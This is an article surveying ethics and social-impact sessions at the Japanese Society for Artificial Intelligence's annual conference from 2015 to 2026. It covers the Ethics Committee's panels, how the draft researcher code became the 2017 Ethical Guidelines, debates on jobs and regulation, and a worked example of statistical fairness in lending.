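# Ethics and social-impact sessions at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2015 to 2026

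## The conference, its Ethics Committee and the kinds of session

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a learned society founded in 1986, holds a national conference every year in late May or June. Researchers from universities and companies present their work there, mostly in Japanese. Since 2015 the programme has included public panels and paper sessions on AI's effects on society and AI researchers' responsibilities to it. The Society's Ethics Committee, a small group of scientists and outsiders, ran the best-known panels. Other groups ran sessions on fairness, AI governance, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can) and AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims and values people intend).

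The conference drew 4,940 participants to Osaka in 2025, up from 3,803 in Hamamatsu the year before, and the number of presentations rose from 946 to 1,186, according to JSAI (2026), the Society's report to its general meeting. For the 2026 conference in Takasaki, JSAI (2026) advertised 1,389 presentations and about 155 exhibition booths. In 2025, more non-members (2,814) than members (2,097) registered, and roughly three in four participants came only to listen. An ethics panel at the conference can therefore reach well beyond the Society's own researchers, even when it is closed to the general public.

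### Planned, organized and general sessions

How speakers are chosen depends on the type of session. A planned session (KS in the programme, "Proposed session" in English) consists of invited talks or a panel, and the committee, research group or company that proposes it picks the speakers. JSAI's *2024年定時社員総会（第39回）* (2024), the annual report for 2023, lists 23 planned sessions, on subjects from housing to game-playing AI. The Ethics Committee is one of many proposers. In 2025, for example, a research project on ethical, legal and social issues in educational technology ran a planned session called "The Future of Education Utilizing AI", with two invited talks, according to Kyoto University's *The 39th Annual Conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2025* (2025).

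An organized session (OS) has a theme and named organisers, but its speakers are researchers who submitted papers. The organisers need not come from the Society's committees. JSAI's *OS-32* (2025) lists a researcher from the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group, as its first organiser, and JSAI's *OS-42* (2025) includes Akiko Murakami of Japan's AI Safety Institute among its organisers. A general session (GS) has no such organisers. It groups submitted papers under a standing subject, with a chair to run the discussion. JSAI's *AI and Society* (2024) shows at least three sessions under that heading in 2024. Authors state which session they would like, but the programme committee makes the final decision, according to JSAI's call for papers, *2026年度 人工知能学会 全国大会（第40回）* (2025).

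The line-up of a planned session reflects whom its proposer wanted the audience to hear. Organized and general sessions are a better guide to what researchers were working on without being asked. Between 2023 and 2025, papers in organized sessions rose from 261 to 407, while papers in general sessions fell from 483 to 422.

The 2018 organized session "AI and Ethics", for example, included *IEEE「倫理的に調和した設計」を用いた議論の場とコミュニティの設計*, in which Ema, Nagakura and Kudo (2018) described how they had brought experts from different fields and industries together for a workshop on a report by the engineering association IEEE. They argued that engineers need settings in which questions of value feel like their own concern, and that organizers of such events should record how they recruited participants and built a community, as well as what was discussed.

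Most of the conference is open only to people who pay. JSAI's flyer *2018年度人工知能学会全国大会（第32回）一般公開企画（無料）* (2018) gives the clearest statement of the rules. That year, the keynote and three planned sessions on the first day, including the Ethics Committee's, were free to anyone who signed in at the desk. Everything else required full registration, which cost 14,000 yen for members and 26,000 yen for non-members, with lower rates for students.

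### The Ethics Committee

JSAI set up its Ethics Committee in 2014. Yutaka Matsuo, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired it in 2017. In JSAI's English report of that year's panel, he recalled that the members had struggled to agree on what AI ethics was, or even on what AI was. In JSAI's slides for the 2016 conference, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), the committee described its mission as clarifying AI's good and bad effects on society, sharing them with the public and discussing them.

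According to the same slides, the committee also had a more defensive motive. Japan was in the middle of an AI boom, and the committee feared that people outside the field would issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought. It wanted to avoid becoming a tool of politics or marketing, and concluded that AI researchers needed to speak publicly for themselves. It therefore decided to write a code of ethics for researchers and ask people whether it was a good idea. So from the start the committee wanted both an open discussion and some influence over how it went.

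The Ethics Committee's membership was unusual for a technical society. Five of its nine members in 2016 were computer scientists: Matsuo, Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda and Hiromitsu Hattori. The others were Satoshi Hase, a science fiction and fantasy writer; Makoto Shiono, a business consultant; Katsue Nagakura, a science writer; and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who studies the relation between technology and society.

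A new chair took over in the summer of 2018, judging by JSAI's notices from that time. This was probably Takeda, of the National Institute of Informatics, who held the post by November 2019. By 2023 the chair was Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, who was also a vice-president of the Society and headed that year's conference. Hattori was the only one of the nine 2016 members still on the committee. Its members still had a mix of backgrounds, and the new ones included the science fiction novelist Taiyo Fujii, the game developer Youichiro Miyake, the legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya and a journalist from the publisher Nikkei BP.

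In 2019 the committee created the AI ELSI Award for work on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of AI. According to JSAI, the first winners were Toshihiro Kamishima, for research on fairness in machine learning, and Kyuri Yamada, for the science fiction comic *AI no Idenshi*.

### Ema's three categories

People at these sessions used the word "ethics" for quite different things. At the 2017 panel Ema proposed a rough sorting into three categories.

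- **Research ethics** concerns the conduct of researchers. It applies to AI as it does to any other science, and scientific misconduct is an example.
- **AI ethics** concerns the rules for developing AI and the effects of AI on society, law and the economy. Ema's examples included a report of March 2017 in which Japan's Cabinet Office responded to public anxiety about AI.
- **Ethical AI** concerns machines that themselves act ethically. The example is Article 9 of the Ethical Guidelines that JSAI adopted in February 2017, under which an AI would have to follow the same rules as the Society's members before it could become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

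Ema compared the scheme to neuroethics, which covers both the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of ethics. The scheme was useful for showing who needed to take part in a discussion. Engineers and academics can largely write a code of conduct for themselves, but writing rules for AI and its social effects also requires policymakers, economists, sociologists and ethicists. Ema placed most of the Ethical Guidelines under research ethics. The texts by IEEE and by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, fell mainly under AI ethics and partly under ethical AI.

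These categories overlap. Under Article 4 of the Guidelines, members should recognise that AI may bring new inequality and discrimination. This is a duty of researchers (research ethics) concerning a social effect (AI ethics). Later speakers also divided the field differently. In *Explicability as an AI Principle*, Kamiura (2025) listed four approaches: case studies and technical surveys, governance, technologies for alignment, and philosophy. Alignment is a separate category in this list, but in Ema's scheme it would have to fit under ethical AI or be split between ethical AI and the rules for developing AI.

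### The sessions year by year

The table lists the committee's known sessions at the annual conference and a few by other organisers. English titles are translations where the original is Japanese.

| Year | Place | Session | Organiser | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hakodate | Open discussion | Ethics Committee | Effects of AI on society |
| 2016 | Kitakyushu | Open discussion: JSAI Ethics Committee | Ethics Committee | Draft code of ethics for AI researchers |
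| 2017 | Nagoya | Open discussion | Ethics Committee | Ethical Guidelines and principles from abroad |
| 2018 | Kagoshima | World Trends in AI-Related Security Technology | Ethics Committee, with two partner groups | Autonomous weapons |
| 2019 | Niigata | Is There Freedom in AI Research? | Ethics Committee | First steps in response to AI ethics worldwide |
| 2020 | Online | *No public record found of a committee session* | | |
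| 2021 | Online | *No public record found of a committee session* | | |
| 2022 | Kyoto | Creativity by AI, and Copyright | Ethics Committee | Copyright |
| 2023 | Kumamoto | Humans Are Losing in Art Too (probably the committee's session) | Ethics Committee | Whether AI can "hack" human taste |
| 2024 | Hamamatsu | AI and Society (GS-11); *no public record found of a committee session* | Programme committee | Submitted papers |
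| 2025 | Osaka | ELSI session, exact title uncertain | Ethics Committee and others | Ethical, legal and social implications |
| 2025 | Osaka | OS-4 | Moto Kamiura and four others | AI ethics |
| 2025 | Osaka | The Future of Education Utilizing AI (KS-29) | Educational technology project | AI in education |
| 2026 | Takasaki | *No public record found of a committee session* | | |

The 2018 session was closer to a briefing than a debate. The committee's announcement, *【開催告知】2018年度人工知能学会全国大会 企画セッション「AIに関わる安全保障技術を巡る世界の潮流」（2018/6/5）* (JSAI, 2018), cited two protests that spring. AI researchers worldwide, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, had announced that they would stop cooperating with KAIST, a South Korean institute, over research on "killer robots". More than 3,000 Google employees had asked their chief executive to withdraw from a Pentagon project. The committee thought technical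 experts needed a chance to learn the facts. It invited Heigo Sato, a security scholar at Takushoku University, and Kentaro Minami, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for lethal autonomous weapons, who had attended the UN expert meetings on them. Each had half an hour, and the audience had 20 minutes for questions. The partners were Beneficial AI Japan and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit.

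According to the annual report, the committee held a planned session in 2023, but the report does not identify it. It was probably the session on art, since three of the four speakers (Hiroshi Nakagawa, Ohya and Takahashi of the company CuePoint) sat on the committee at the time and the fourth, Takeda, had chaired it.

There is less evidence for 2025. The committee's list of notices on JSAI's website has no entry for a session at the annual conference in 2024, 2025 or 2026. But a participant's blog post, Hokkaido University's *JSAI 2025* (2025), mentions an ELSI session that the writer and others organised "with the society ethics board". A missing notice is therefore weak evidence that no session took place, and the blanks for 2020, 2021, 2024 and 2026 should be read as unknown. The committee remained active, holding a session at the Society's joint workshop in late 2025 and posting recommendations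 for the Society's 40th anniversary on 13 June 2026, the day after the Takasaki conference closed.

### Limits of the record

Most of what outsiders can learn about these panels comes from the people who organised them. Ema co-moderated the 2017 panel, gave its first talk and later signed the committee's report on the 2019 award ceremony. In 2016, according to JSAI's notices, the committee published an account of the open discussion and its replies to comments collected in the hall. Such reports are good evidence of who spoke and what positions they took, but much weaker evidence of which arguments persuaded anyone, because the organisers chose what to include.

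The reports are also summaries. The 2017 English report condenses Ema's and Matsuo's talks and omits the panel discussion, which JSAI reported only in Japanese. Recordings are available only for a short time. JSAI had ended access to its 2024 recordings by 4 July 2024, about five weeks after the conference, according to JSAI's *2024年度 人工知能学会全国大会(第38回)* (2024). JSAI (2026) set 15 July as the last day for the 2026 recordings and excluded two planned sessions altogether.

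Papers, at least the older ones, are easier to find. Anyone can read Fukuhara's *Challenges for AI which promotes humans' ethical behaviors* (2018) on J-STAGE, Japan's public platform for academic journals, and JSAI posted the password for the 2024 papers on the conference website a few weeks after the event. For 2025 and 2026, readers must log in or enter a password on the programme pages to open a paper, so non-participants can often see only the abstract.

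Audience opinion is the hardest thing to establish because there is no regular survey at the ethics sessions. JSAI reported the makeup of the audience at the 2017 panel, almost half of whom were members and the rest from the general public. The Society sent out a questionnaire about the 2023 conference as a whole, and its board heard the results that July, but the annual report does not include any of the answers.

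## Jobs, regulation and the duties of researchers

The Ethics Committee held its first open discussion at the annual conference on 1 June 2015, at Future University Hakodate. Matsuo, the organiser, summarised the committee's two earlier meetings, then asked the panel whether AI would increase or reduce the number of occupations, whether society should regulate AI, and what should matter most to the committee.

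The main source for the answers is the committee's own account, JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016) ("Third Meeting of the JSAI Ethics Committee"), which summarises most of them in a sentence or two. The lecture hall was full and the audience asked many questions, but the account omits them. Six committee members (Nishida, Hori, Takeda, Hase, Shiono and Hattori) sat on the panel with Kurihara, then at the University of Electro-Communications, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, of the media company Dwango's AI laboratory. Hitoshi Matsubara, the Society's president, also joined in. The account attributes no answer to Hori.

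### Jobs

Several speakers expected people to do less work for money. Yamakawa thought there would be fewer occupations that humans have to do themselves. Kurihara thought people would do less work to earn a living, while ways of working became more varied. Shiono, the business consultant, thought there would be fewer jobs if a job is defined as something that counts towards gross domestic product, but that people would spend more time on vegetable gardens and volunteer work.

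Hattori expected mechanical work to decline and other work to grow. Takeda argued from history, citing the shifts from farming to manufacturing and from manufacturing to services. He thought AI would reduce the work available, but that the workers it freed would find new occupations.

Hase, the novelist, expected the number of occupations to grow overall, although some would decline for a time. He was concerned about individuals, because he thought professionals who build a career over many years would see wider income gaps and find it harder to plan their careers. Nishida, whose predictions were the most specific, expected work that moves people emotionally, such as professional sport, to matter more, along with outstanding teachers, researchers and science communicators. He expected demand for university professors, who do a bit of everything, to fall sharply. He also suggested that teaching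 AI about human society might become an occupation.

According to the committee, almost all the speakers agreed that occupations would not disappear but that the balance between them would change. Productivity would rise, and the surplus would support "fourth" and "fifth" industries beyond services. People want to work and learn, so new jobs would appear. But individuals would find it harder to keep their skills useful.

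This consensus is about occupations, whereas Shiono and Kurihara were talking about the amount of paid work. An occupation can survive with a tenth of its former workers, so the consensus is compatible with a large loss of jobs. It is also hard to test because it included no date or number. Six months later the Nomura Research Institute, a consultancy, estimated that AI and robots could replace 49% of Japan's workforce, but this was not a forecast of unemployment. The committee listed the press release announcing the estimate among the references of an article on AI and ethics in JSAI's journal in September 2016.

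The panel's point about skills has held up better. The Science Council of Japan's *生成AIを受容・活用する社会の実現に向けて* ("Towards a Society That Accepts and Uses Generative AI") (2025) recommends support for retraining, as well as training to narrow regional gaps. These policy proposals show that the Council expects workers to need help, but they do not measure how many jobs AI has removed or created.

In the 2016 article, the committee also suggested that if AI could judge workers' efforts fairly, society could distribute wealth according to effort. It wrote that this would solve the free-rider problem, which it called the fatal flaw of socialist states, but admitted that the idea might be too optimistic. In that passage, it did not discuss the drawback that an employer or government could measure effort this way only by watching people closely while they work.

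### Regulation

The panel disagreed more about regulation. Matsubara and Takeda either opposed regulating AI or doubted that it was possible. JSAI's account doesn't separate these two views or give an argument for either. In answer to the third question, Takeda said he expected humans to design AI for the next 20 years or so. He therefore wanted the committee to think carefully about the ethics of designers, apparently as an alternative to regulation. He added that artefacts may do harm because, unlike living things, they have not gone through a process of selection.

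Other speakers would accept regulation under certain conditions:

- Hattori supported it where there is a visible risk.
- Kurihara thought the question hard to settle in principle, because people change too, but he would regulate where it seemed reasonable in present circumstances.
- Hase saw a case for restricting risky things until society was ready for them.
- Yamakawa wanted some limits on how people use AI.
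- Nishida wanted humans to keep the final say in evaluating people and in important decisions about society.

These conditions would lead to quite different laws. A rule like Hattori's would miss any danger nobody had yet noticed. Hase's restrictions would end once society had adapted, while Nishida's would presumably remain even if machines became better judges than people. Yamakawa's answer covers use, and the account does not record his view on limits on research.

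Shiono challenged the question of whether to regulate AI, which he compared to asking whether to regulate telephones or the internet after someone has used them to commit a crime. He said the answer depends on the purpose, and ultimately on what people consider good and bad. He also warned that regulation always reflects the intentions and power of the regulator, and that regulators might use AI themselves while the people they regulate could not. This is a good argument against rules that exempt the government, but a weaker one against rules that also bind it. Leaving AI unregulated would also give power to the companies and agencies that already have the best systems.

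By September 2016 the committee had moved on to more concrete legal problems. Its article in JSAI's journal noted that Japan's data protection law covers information that can identify a person, so the law's scope changes as software gets better at identifying people. It also discussed speed limits, which officials set with a points formula that takes account of nearby houses and the number of lanes and junctions. A self-driving car could instead adjust its speed from moment to moment to suit the weather and the number of pedestrians, which might serve the purpose of the limits better. The committee also asked whether people need a "right to be overlooked" once street cameras can detect every minor traffic offence.

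According to the article, the committee thought existing law could largely handle liability for cars up to level 3 automation, which still rely on a human driver. At level 4, where the car drives itself under set conditions, the manufacturer might be responsible for some accidents, and insurance would have to change.

Japanese policy later came close to what Matsubara and Takeda wanted, though for different stated reasons. In *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022), the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry answered 12 public comments on its AI governance guidelines. One commenter asked what anyone would gain by following guidelines without legal force, and feared that nobody would consult them. The ministry replied that binding rules across all sectors were not appropriate for the time being, because AI was still developing and its risks varied with use and design.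 This leaves room for rules on particular uses, as Yamakawa had suggested. The Science Council of Japan has since recommended flexible governance shared among many parties, with open rule-making and adequate disclosure by companies.

### What the committee should do

Most answers to the third question were about the committee's relationship with the public. Hattori wanted to talk with the humanities and with society, and to convey that AI technology is not frightening. Hase wanted to communicate in a way that would make AI's impact easier to accept. Kurihara thought it mattered how AI looks to people today. Matsubara wanted to carefully adjust the points where people and AI meet, taking account of people's insecurities. Nishida made the most practical proposal, which was for the Society to write and share a list of AI's possibilities, advantages and disadvantages.

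Shiono brought up the gap between people who can use AI and people who cannot. Yamakawa wanted to consider how AI could serve scientific progress and human survival.

Hattori and Hase came close to treating public concern as a communication problem. Nishida's list would at least have included the disadvantages. Takeda was the only speaker to put the conduct of AI's makers first, which became the committee's main subject the following year.

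### The draft code and Tsuchiya's argument

The committee presented a draft code of ethics for AI researchers at the open discussion in Kitakyushu on 6 June 2016. In his slides for JSAI, Matsuo described it as the committee's response to the risk that outsiders would issue careless "laws of AI".

In the September article, the committee wrote that it had long wanted something as simple and clear as the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, but that there were too many issues to summarise so easily.

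The draft that JSAI put online had ten articles and a notice that it was not the Society's official view. It applied to all AI researchers, including non-members, and they were to pledge to follow it. Among other duties, researchers had to warn society about potential dangers of their work. If they harmed someone unintentionally, they should repair the damage or, failing that, reduce it. If they found someone misusing AI, they had to demand an explanation and, if it was not a good one, take steps to prevent the misuse.

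Shun Tsuchiya (spelled Tutiya in JSAI's English texts), of Japan's national institution for academic degrees and university reform, responded with two slides. In the first, which JSAI posted with the others, he asked why AI researchers may not yet speak about the ethics of AI. He answered that they had not decided what responsibility they bear to society for their results, and that they are only one part of a society that contains AI, so they have no special authority over how that society should look.

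He supported a code for both reasons. It would let researchers settle their responsibilities and show that they understood ordinary ethics as citizens and were willing to explain their expert knowledge clearly. He wrote that they needed to declare that they were not a cult, and he compared the code to the Hippocratic oath.

Matsuo and Tsuchiya both wanted a code, but for different purposes. Matsuo wanted researchers to have a stronger voice in the debate about AI, while Tsuchiya thought they first had to earn that voice by saying what the public could expect of them. Tsuchiya gave the better reason for a code about researchers' conduct, because Matsuo's fear of careless laws would equally have justified a statement about AI itself, without any duties for the people who make it.

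Tsuchiya then sorted nine of the ten articles into duties researchers have as citizens and duties they have as experts. He left out Article 1, on contributing to humanity. The table shows his sorting and where each subject ended up in the Ethical Guidelines of February 2017.

| Draft code, June 2016 | Tsuchiya's sorting | Ethical Guidelines, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Not sorted | Article 1 |
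| 2. Honest conduct | Expert | Article 6 |
| 3. Fairness | Citizen | Article 4 |
| 4. Constant self-improvement | Expert | Article 8 |
| 5. Verification and warning | Expert | Article 7 |
| 6. Enlightening society | Expert | Article 8 |
| 7. Compliance with law | Citizen | Article 2 |
| 8. Not harming others | Citizen | Article 2 |
| 9. Privacy | Citizen | Article 3 |
| 10. Accountability | Expert | Article 7 |
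| No equivalent | | Article 5 (safety) |
| No equivalent | | Article 9 (AI's own compliance) |

The 1996 code of the Information Processing Society of Japan set a precedent for this division by listing members' duties under "as members of society" and "as professionals". Tsuchiya also wrote in his slides that the expert articles overlapped and needed tidying, and that the code should include a clause about following it and getting others to follow it. He advised researchers not to promise what they could not do.

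The committee posted its replies to the audience's comments on 30 June 2016, according to JSAI's notices.

### From the draft code to the Ethical Guidelines

After the conference, the committee invited comments online, and it heard from ethics specialists and the editors of the Society's journal. Matsuo (2017), the chair's English explanation of the Guidelines, places the specialists' comments before a revised draft of December 2016. The Korean translation of JSAI's explanation places them after that draft and before further revisions. Because so many people commented, it is difficult to trace any particular change to the discussion in Kitakyushu.

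The order of the articles in the Guidelines does fit Tsuchiya's sorting, however. Articles 2 to 4 cover the subjects he assigned to citizens, and Articles 6 to 8 cover those he assigned to experts. The committee may have followed his advice or taken the same division from older codes.

The Guidelines are narrower and weaker than the draft. They apply to members of the Society, who "try" to act on them, whereas the draft applied to every AI researcher. The draft required researchers to eliminate threats to human safety; in JSAI's Japanese version of the final text, members try to do so. The duties to prevent misuse and protect whistle-blowers also became duties to make an effort. The final text omits the list of forbidden grounds for discrimination, which included race, religion, sex and disability, and the duties to repair unintended harm and to demand an explanation from people who misuse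 AI. These changes are in line with Tsuchiya's advice not to promise too much, but some of the lost duties were within researchers' power, since a research group can usually do something about damage that its own system has caused.

A few firm duties remained: members must respect the law, examine the consequences of the AI they develop, and warn society about potential dangers. The new Article 5 also made them responsible for safety and control, including giving users suitable information and warnings.

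The committee also removed a provision from the draft that required researchers to take responsibility for their actions and the results if they judged that existing law did not fit the technology. The provision could be read as permission to break an outdated law, provided the researcher accepted the consequences. The Guidelines require members to respect the law.

The attitude to the public changed most. In the draft, researchers were to "enlighten" society and argue for what they believed correct when society misunderstood AI. In the Guidelines, members should instead engage in dialogue, recognising that society has many voices and learning from them. The final text was more modest on this point than the draft and several of the answers in 2015.

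The preamble also changed. According to the draft, AI's versatility and potential autonomy meant that research could harm society whether or not the researcher intended it. The preamble of JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) mentions only harm from "abuse or misuse". This puts more of the blame on bad users, although the articles on safety and on examining consequences still cover accidents.

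The Guidelines were not enforced, and Matsuo wrote that there was no pressing plan to check whether submitted papers or research projects complied. The aim was to start a conversation and to state "what is obvious", that the Society's research is for the benefit of society. If most members or the public wanted a practical procedure, the committee would consider revising the text. Matsuo also quoted Tsuchiya's praise for the Society for making clear that researchers "are not mad scientists". Judging by the slides, the quotation represents Tsuchiya's support accurately but omits his view that researchers were not yet entitled to speak on the ethics of AI.

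### Researchers' duties after 2017

In an essay from 2019 or later on what AI researchers should do, the computer scientist Hiroshi Maruyama accepted the Society's Guidelines as universal principles but named three more urgent tasks: describing the technology correctly, thinking harder about its real threats, and facing the uncomfortable questions that their research raises. He mentioned face recognition that invades privacy, fake news that threatens democracy, and business software that worsens working conditions. He argued that researchers should not reply that every technology has a good and a bad side and that the technology itself is not to blame.

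Maruyama's first task resembles the draft's old duty to correct misunderstandings. But he counted excessive expectations as well as excessive fear among the errors, so researchers would sometimes have to lower people's expectations of AI.

On 25 April 2023, according to JSAI's list of notices, the Society posted a message on large generative models, the kind of AI that produces text and images. The title presents it as coming from the Society as a whole, whereas the 2016 draft code was expressly not the Society's official view.

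Another Japanese engineering society, the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers, took a position on the same subject. In *いわゆる「生成系AI」について* ("On So-Called 'Generative AI'"), its president, Kawazoe, opposed an indiscriminate halt to research. Kawazoe wrote that researchers should try to foresee the consequences of their work and check training data for legal and ethical problems, but left the deployment of trained models and the use of their output to public and political debate. This division is convenient for engineers, since many harms appear only once people use a system. However, Kawazoe also called on the institute to use its technical expertise to help solve such problems.

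The Ethics Committee announced its 2023 planned session on 21 April, four days before the Society's message. This was probably the session on art, which dealt with AI's influence on human taste rather than a code of conduct for researchers. The committee issued its recommendations for JSAI's 40th anniversary on 13 June 2026.

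## Fairness and copyright: engineering or institutional remedies

By 2019 governments, companies and engineering bodies had published so many statements on AI ethics that the Ethics Committee turned to what researchers should do about them. On 4 June, at the conference in Niigata, it held a planned session called "Is There Freedom in AI Research?". Hideaki Takeda, by then the committee's chair, moderated, and the session was free and open to anyone, according to JSAI's announcement (2019). The committee's own report on the discussion (JSAI, 2019) contains no direct answer to the question in the title.

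Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, opened with a list of ethics documents from Japan and abroad, and observed that they increasingly mentioned fairness, accountability and transparency rather than autonomous AI or artificial general intelligence. The report includes no counts, so the size of the shift is unclear. Nakagawa added that fairness and explanation depend on trust, and that people need to ask whether they are trusting an organisation, a person or the data. He expected AI to help manage people's data from before birth until death, and thought that users of AI, as well as its makers, would have to consider its ethics.

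### The panel on remedies

Takeda asked the panel how their fields should balance technical remedies against institutional ones, such as laws and social programmes.

Masaki Suwa, of Omron Sinic X, gave the clearest case for an institutional remedy. He feared that insurers could shut out vulnerable people once AI reduced uncertainty. Insurance spreads losses among people who do not know which of them will suffer one. If an insurer can predict who will fall ill, it can charge those people more or refuse them. More accurate predictions make this problem worse, so engineers cannot solve it by improving the model. Suwa concluded that institutions would have to respond when companies deployed the technology.

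Ema pointed out that companies may recognise that fairness matters while society and their own organisations are structurally unfair. She wanted the debate on AI ethics to prompt people to re-examine those structures. This would be a much larger task than correcting a model, and the report names no institution to do it.

Nakagawa contrasted two approaches to the trolley problem, the dilemma of whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. He said that in Japan, lawyers and ethicists tend to raise the problem and engineers try to build an AI that can solve it. He had heard that in Germany, engineers see their job as designing a traffic system in which the problem does not arise. Such a system could involve road layouts and speed limits as well as software. Nakagawa therefore called for a "mixed zone" where people from different fields could discuss the problem.

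The other three speakers said less about particular remedies:

- Masahiko Osawa of Keio University, who studies interaction between people and artificial agents, thought the field could easily pursue both kinds of remedy because it works on people's impressions of technology.
- Takako Yoshida of the Tokyo Institute of Technology said that human-centred design does not separate technology from society, but that discussion across disciplines in general remained difficult. In her opening remarks she had asked who is responsible when a person and a robot operate on a patient together and something goes wrong.
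- Naoki Asakawa, a journalist at Nikkei BP, said that countries strike the balance differently. He cited the public hearings on Facebook, which had encouraged research on ethical AI, and wanted ordinary users in the discussion from the start.

Nobody on the panel defended a purely technical answer. Takeda ended the session by announcing the committee's new AI ELSI Award.

Later that week, on 7 June, researchers presented four submitted papers in an organised session called "AI and Ethics". According to JSAI, its organisers were Nobutsugu Kanzaki, Minao Kukita and Hiromitsu Hattori, a founding member of the Ethics Committee. Ema and Nagakura presented one paper with Takanori Fujita, and Koichi Hori co-wrote another. Hattori, Ema, Nagakura and Hori were four of the committee's nine members in 2016, so the session was not a very independent check on the committee's interests.

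### The engineering position

On 5 June, the day after the panel, a planned session covered "Engineering Approaches to Explainability, Fairness and Safety in Machine Learning". Fukushima, of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, gave the introduction. In his slides, he noted that Japan, the European Commission and the OECD had all adopted principles for AI, and asked how to build a system that satisfied them.

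Fukushima traced the difficulty to the way engineers make such systems. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule, for example that a temperature above 90°C means a fault. In machine learning, engineers supply examples of normal and faulty readings, and the computer derives the boundary from them. Nobody has written a full specification of correct behaviour, so testers may not know whether a result is right. Adding one example to the training data can also change how the system handles other inputs. As an example of an untested case, Fukushima cited a system that Volvo developed and exported to detect large animals on the road, which recognised deer but not kangaroos.

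His remedy was a new branch of software engineering for AI, which JST had proposed in December 2018. JST also hoped that AI quality would become a competitive strength for Japanese industry. That prospect gave companies a reason to take part, though a commercial interest in quality may not extend to harms customers never notice.

#### Explanations and safety

Kawamura, also of JST, discussed explainability through a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to a timeline in JST's slides, one group of researchers would build explainable models while another turned psychological theories of explanation into a computational model.

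Audience members questioned the psychological approach. One asked whether an explanation that satisfied the user would be good enough even if nobody knew whether it was correct. Others asked how to validate explanations, and whether "trust" meant a system's reliability or a person's feeling about it. In JSAI's published questions and answers, the speakers listed all three questions as hard to answer and still under investigation. A convincing but false explanation could be worse than none, because it would discourage people from challenging a bad decision.

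The speakers, two engineers from the car-parts maker Denso, were more specific about safety. Someone asked about Mobileye's plan to use simple, explainable rules for self-driving cars. In a written answer, the speakers described Mobileye's model as a safeguard around a machine-learning system. The learned system normally drives, while fixed formulas calculate limits such as how close the car may come to the one in front before it must brake. At a junction with poor visibility, the car slows enough to be able to stop if someone steps out.

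However, the formulas depend on correct perception. If the car does not detect a pedestrian, it cannot calculate a safe distance from them. The speakers thought perception would be hard to implement with written rules, and called its safety and explainability an open problem.

Another questioner doubted that anyone could guarantee the performance of machine learning and suggested guaranteeing the development process instead. The speakers wanted to guarantee both. Engineers can measure performance on test data, but no test covers every input, so someone must also check that the engineers built the system properly.

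### Fairness as statistical independence

Toshihiro Kamishima, then at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, gave the fairness talk. He had set out the definitions in a 2017 paper for JSAI. Let S be a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, X all the other information about a person, and Y the decision. The basic criterion is that Y and S are statistically independent. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, A and B, this means

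P(Y = yes | S = A) = P(Y = yes | S = B).

In words, both groups have the same approval rate.

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each group. It considers only the ward where an applicant lives, not the applicant's group. It approves 70% of applications from the north ward and 20% from the south ward.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the north ward | 80 | 20 |
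| Approved in the north (70%) | 56 | 14 |
| Applicants from the south ward | 20 | 80 |
| Approved in the south (20%) | 4 | 16 |
| **Total approved** | **60 of 100** | **30 of 100** |

The bank treats people from the same ward alike, whatever their group. In Kamishima's terms, the loan decision Y is independent of group S given ward X, so there is no direct discrimination. But members of group A are twice as likely to get a loan, which is indirect discrimination. Kamishima's real example was redlining, in which banks put districts with many black residents at a disadvantage.

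If the bank approves a share *n* of northern applications and a share *s* of southern ones, the approval rates are 0.8*n* + 0.2*s* for group A and 0.2*n* + 0.8*s* for group B. These are equal only if *n* = *s*, so to equalize them the bank must either ignore the ward, which is the only information it has, or take the applicant's group into account.

Unequal rates are not always unfair. Kamishima described a university that admits a smaller share of women because more of them apply to its medical school, which rejects most applicants. The right comparison is then between men and women who applied to the same school. By the same reasoning, the bank would pass the test if the ward were an acceptable ground for refusing a loan, but the figures in the table cannot show whether it is.

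Kamishima also described three points at which engineers can intervene. They can alter the training data and then use any ordinary learning method, but it is hard to find a suitable alteration without knowing which method will follow. They can add a fairness condition to the training, which may give the best balance between fairness and accuracy but is harder to design. Or they can train an ordinary model and adjust its decisions afterwards, which is simpler but requires assuming that a fair decision depends only on the ordinary prediction and the sensitive attribute.

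### What the engineers left to law

In the published questions and answers, someone asked whether developers, users or a government body should check fairness. The reply, presumably Kamishima's, was that he had not seen much discussion of this. He personally thought that either a certification company or the developer could do it, because statistical independence is a simple criterion. It is simple to calculate, but a developer has an interest in passing and can choose which groups and which criterion to test.

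Another person asked what to do if privacy law restricts access to the sensitive attribute. The answer was to build a model that predicts the attribute from other data, then make decisions independent of the prediction. This can give misleading results. An auditor of the bank who guessed each applicant's group from the ward would be right 80% of the time, but would find a gap of 50 percentage points instead of the true 30. Guessing people's race from other records also undermines the privacy the law is meant to protect.

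On the choice of sensitive attribute, a questioner suggested that using race is a problem in predicting whether someone will reoffend but probably not in diagnosing a disease. The reply was that the choice depends on the field, and that researchers generally thought it should follow law and similar rules more than technical considerations. The engineers' definition of fairness therefore needs an institutional decision before anyone can apply it. Three scholarly societies, including JSAI, discussed the relation between fairness, law and technology further at a symposium in Tokyo in January 2020.

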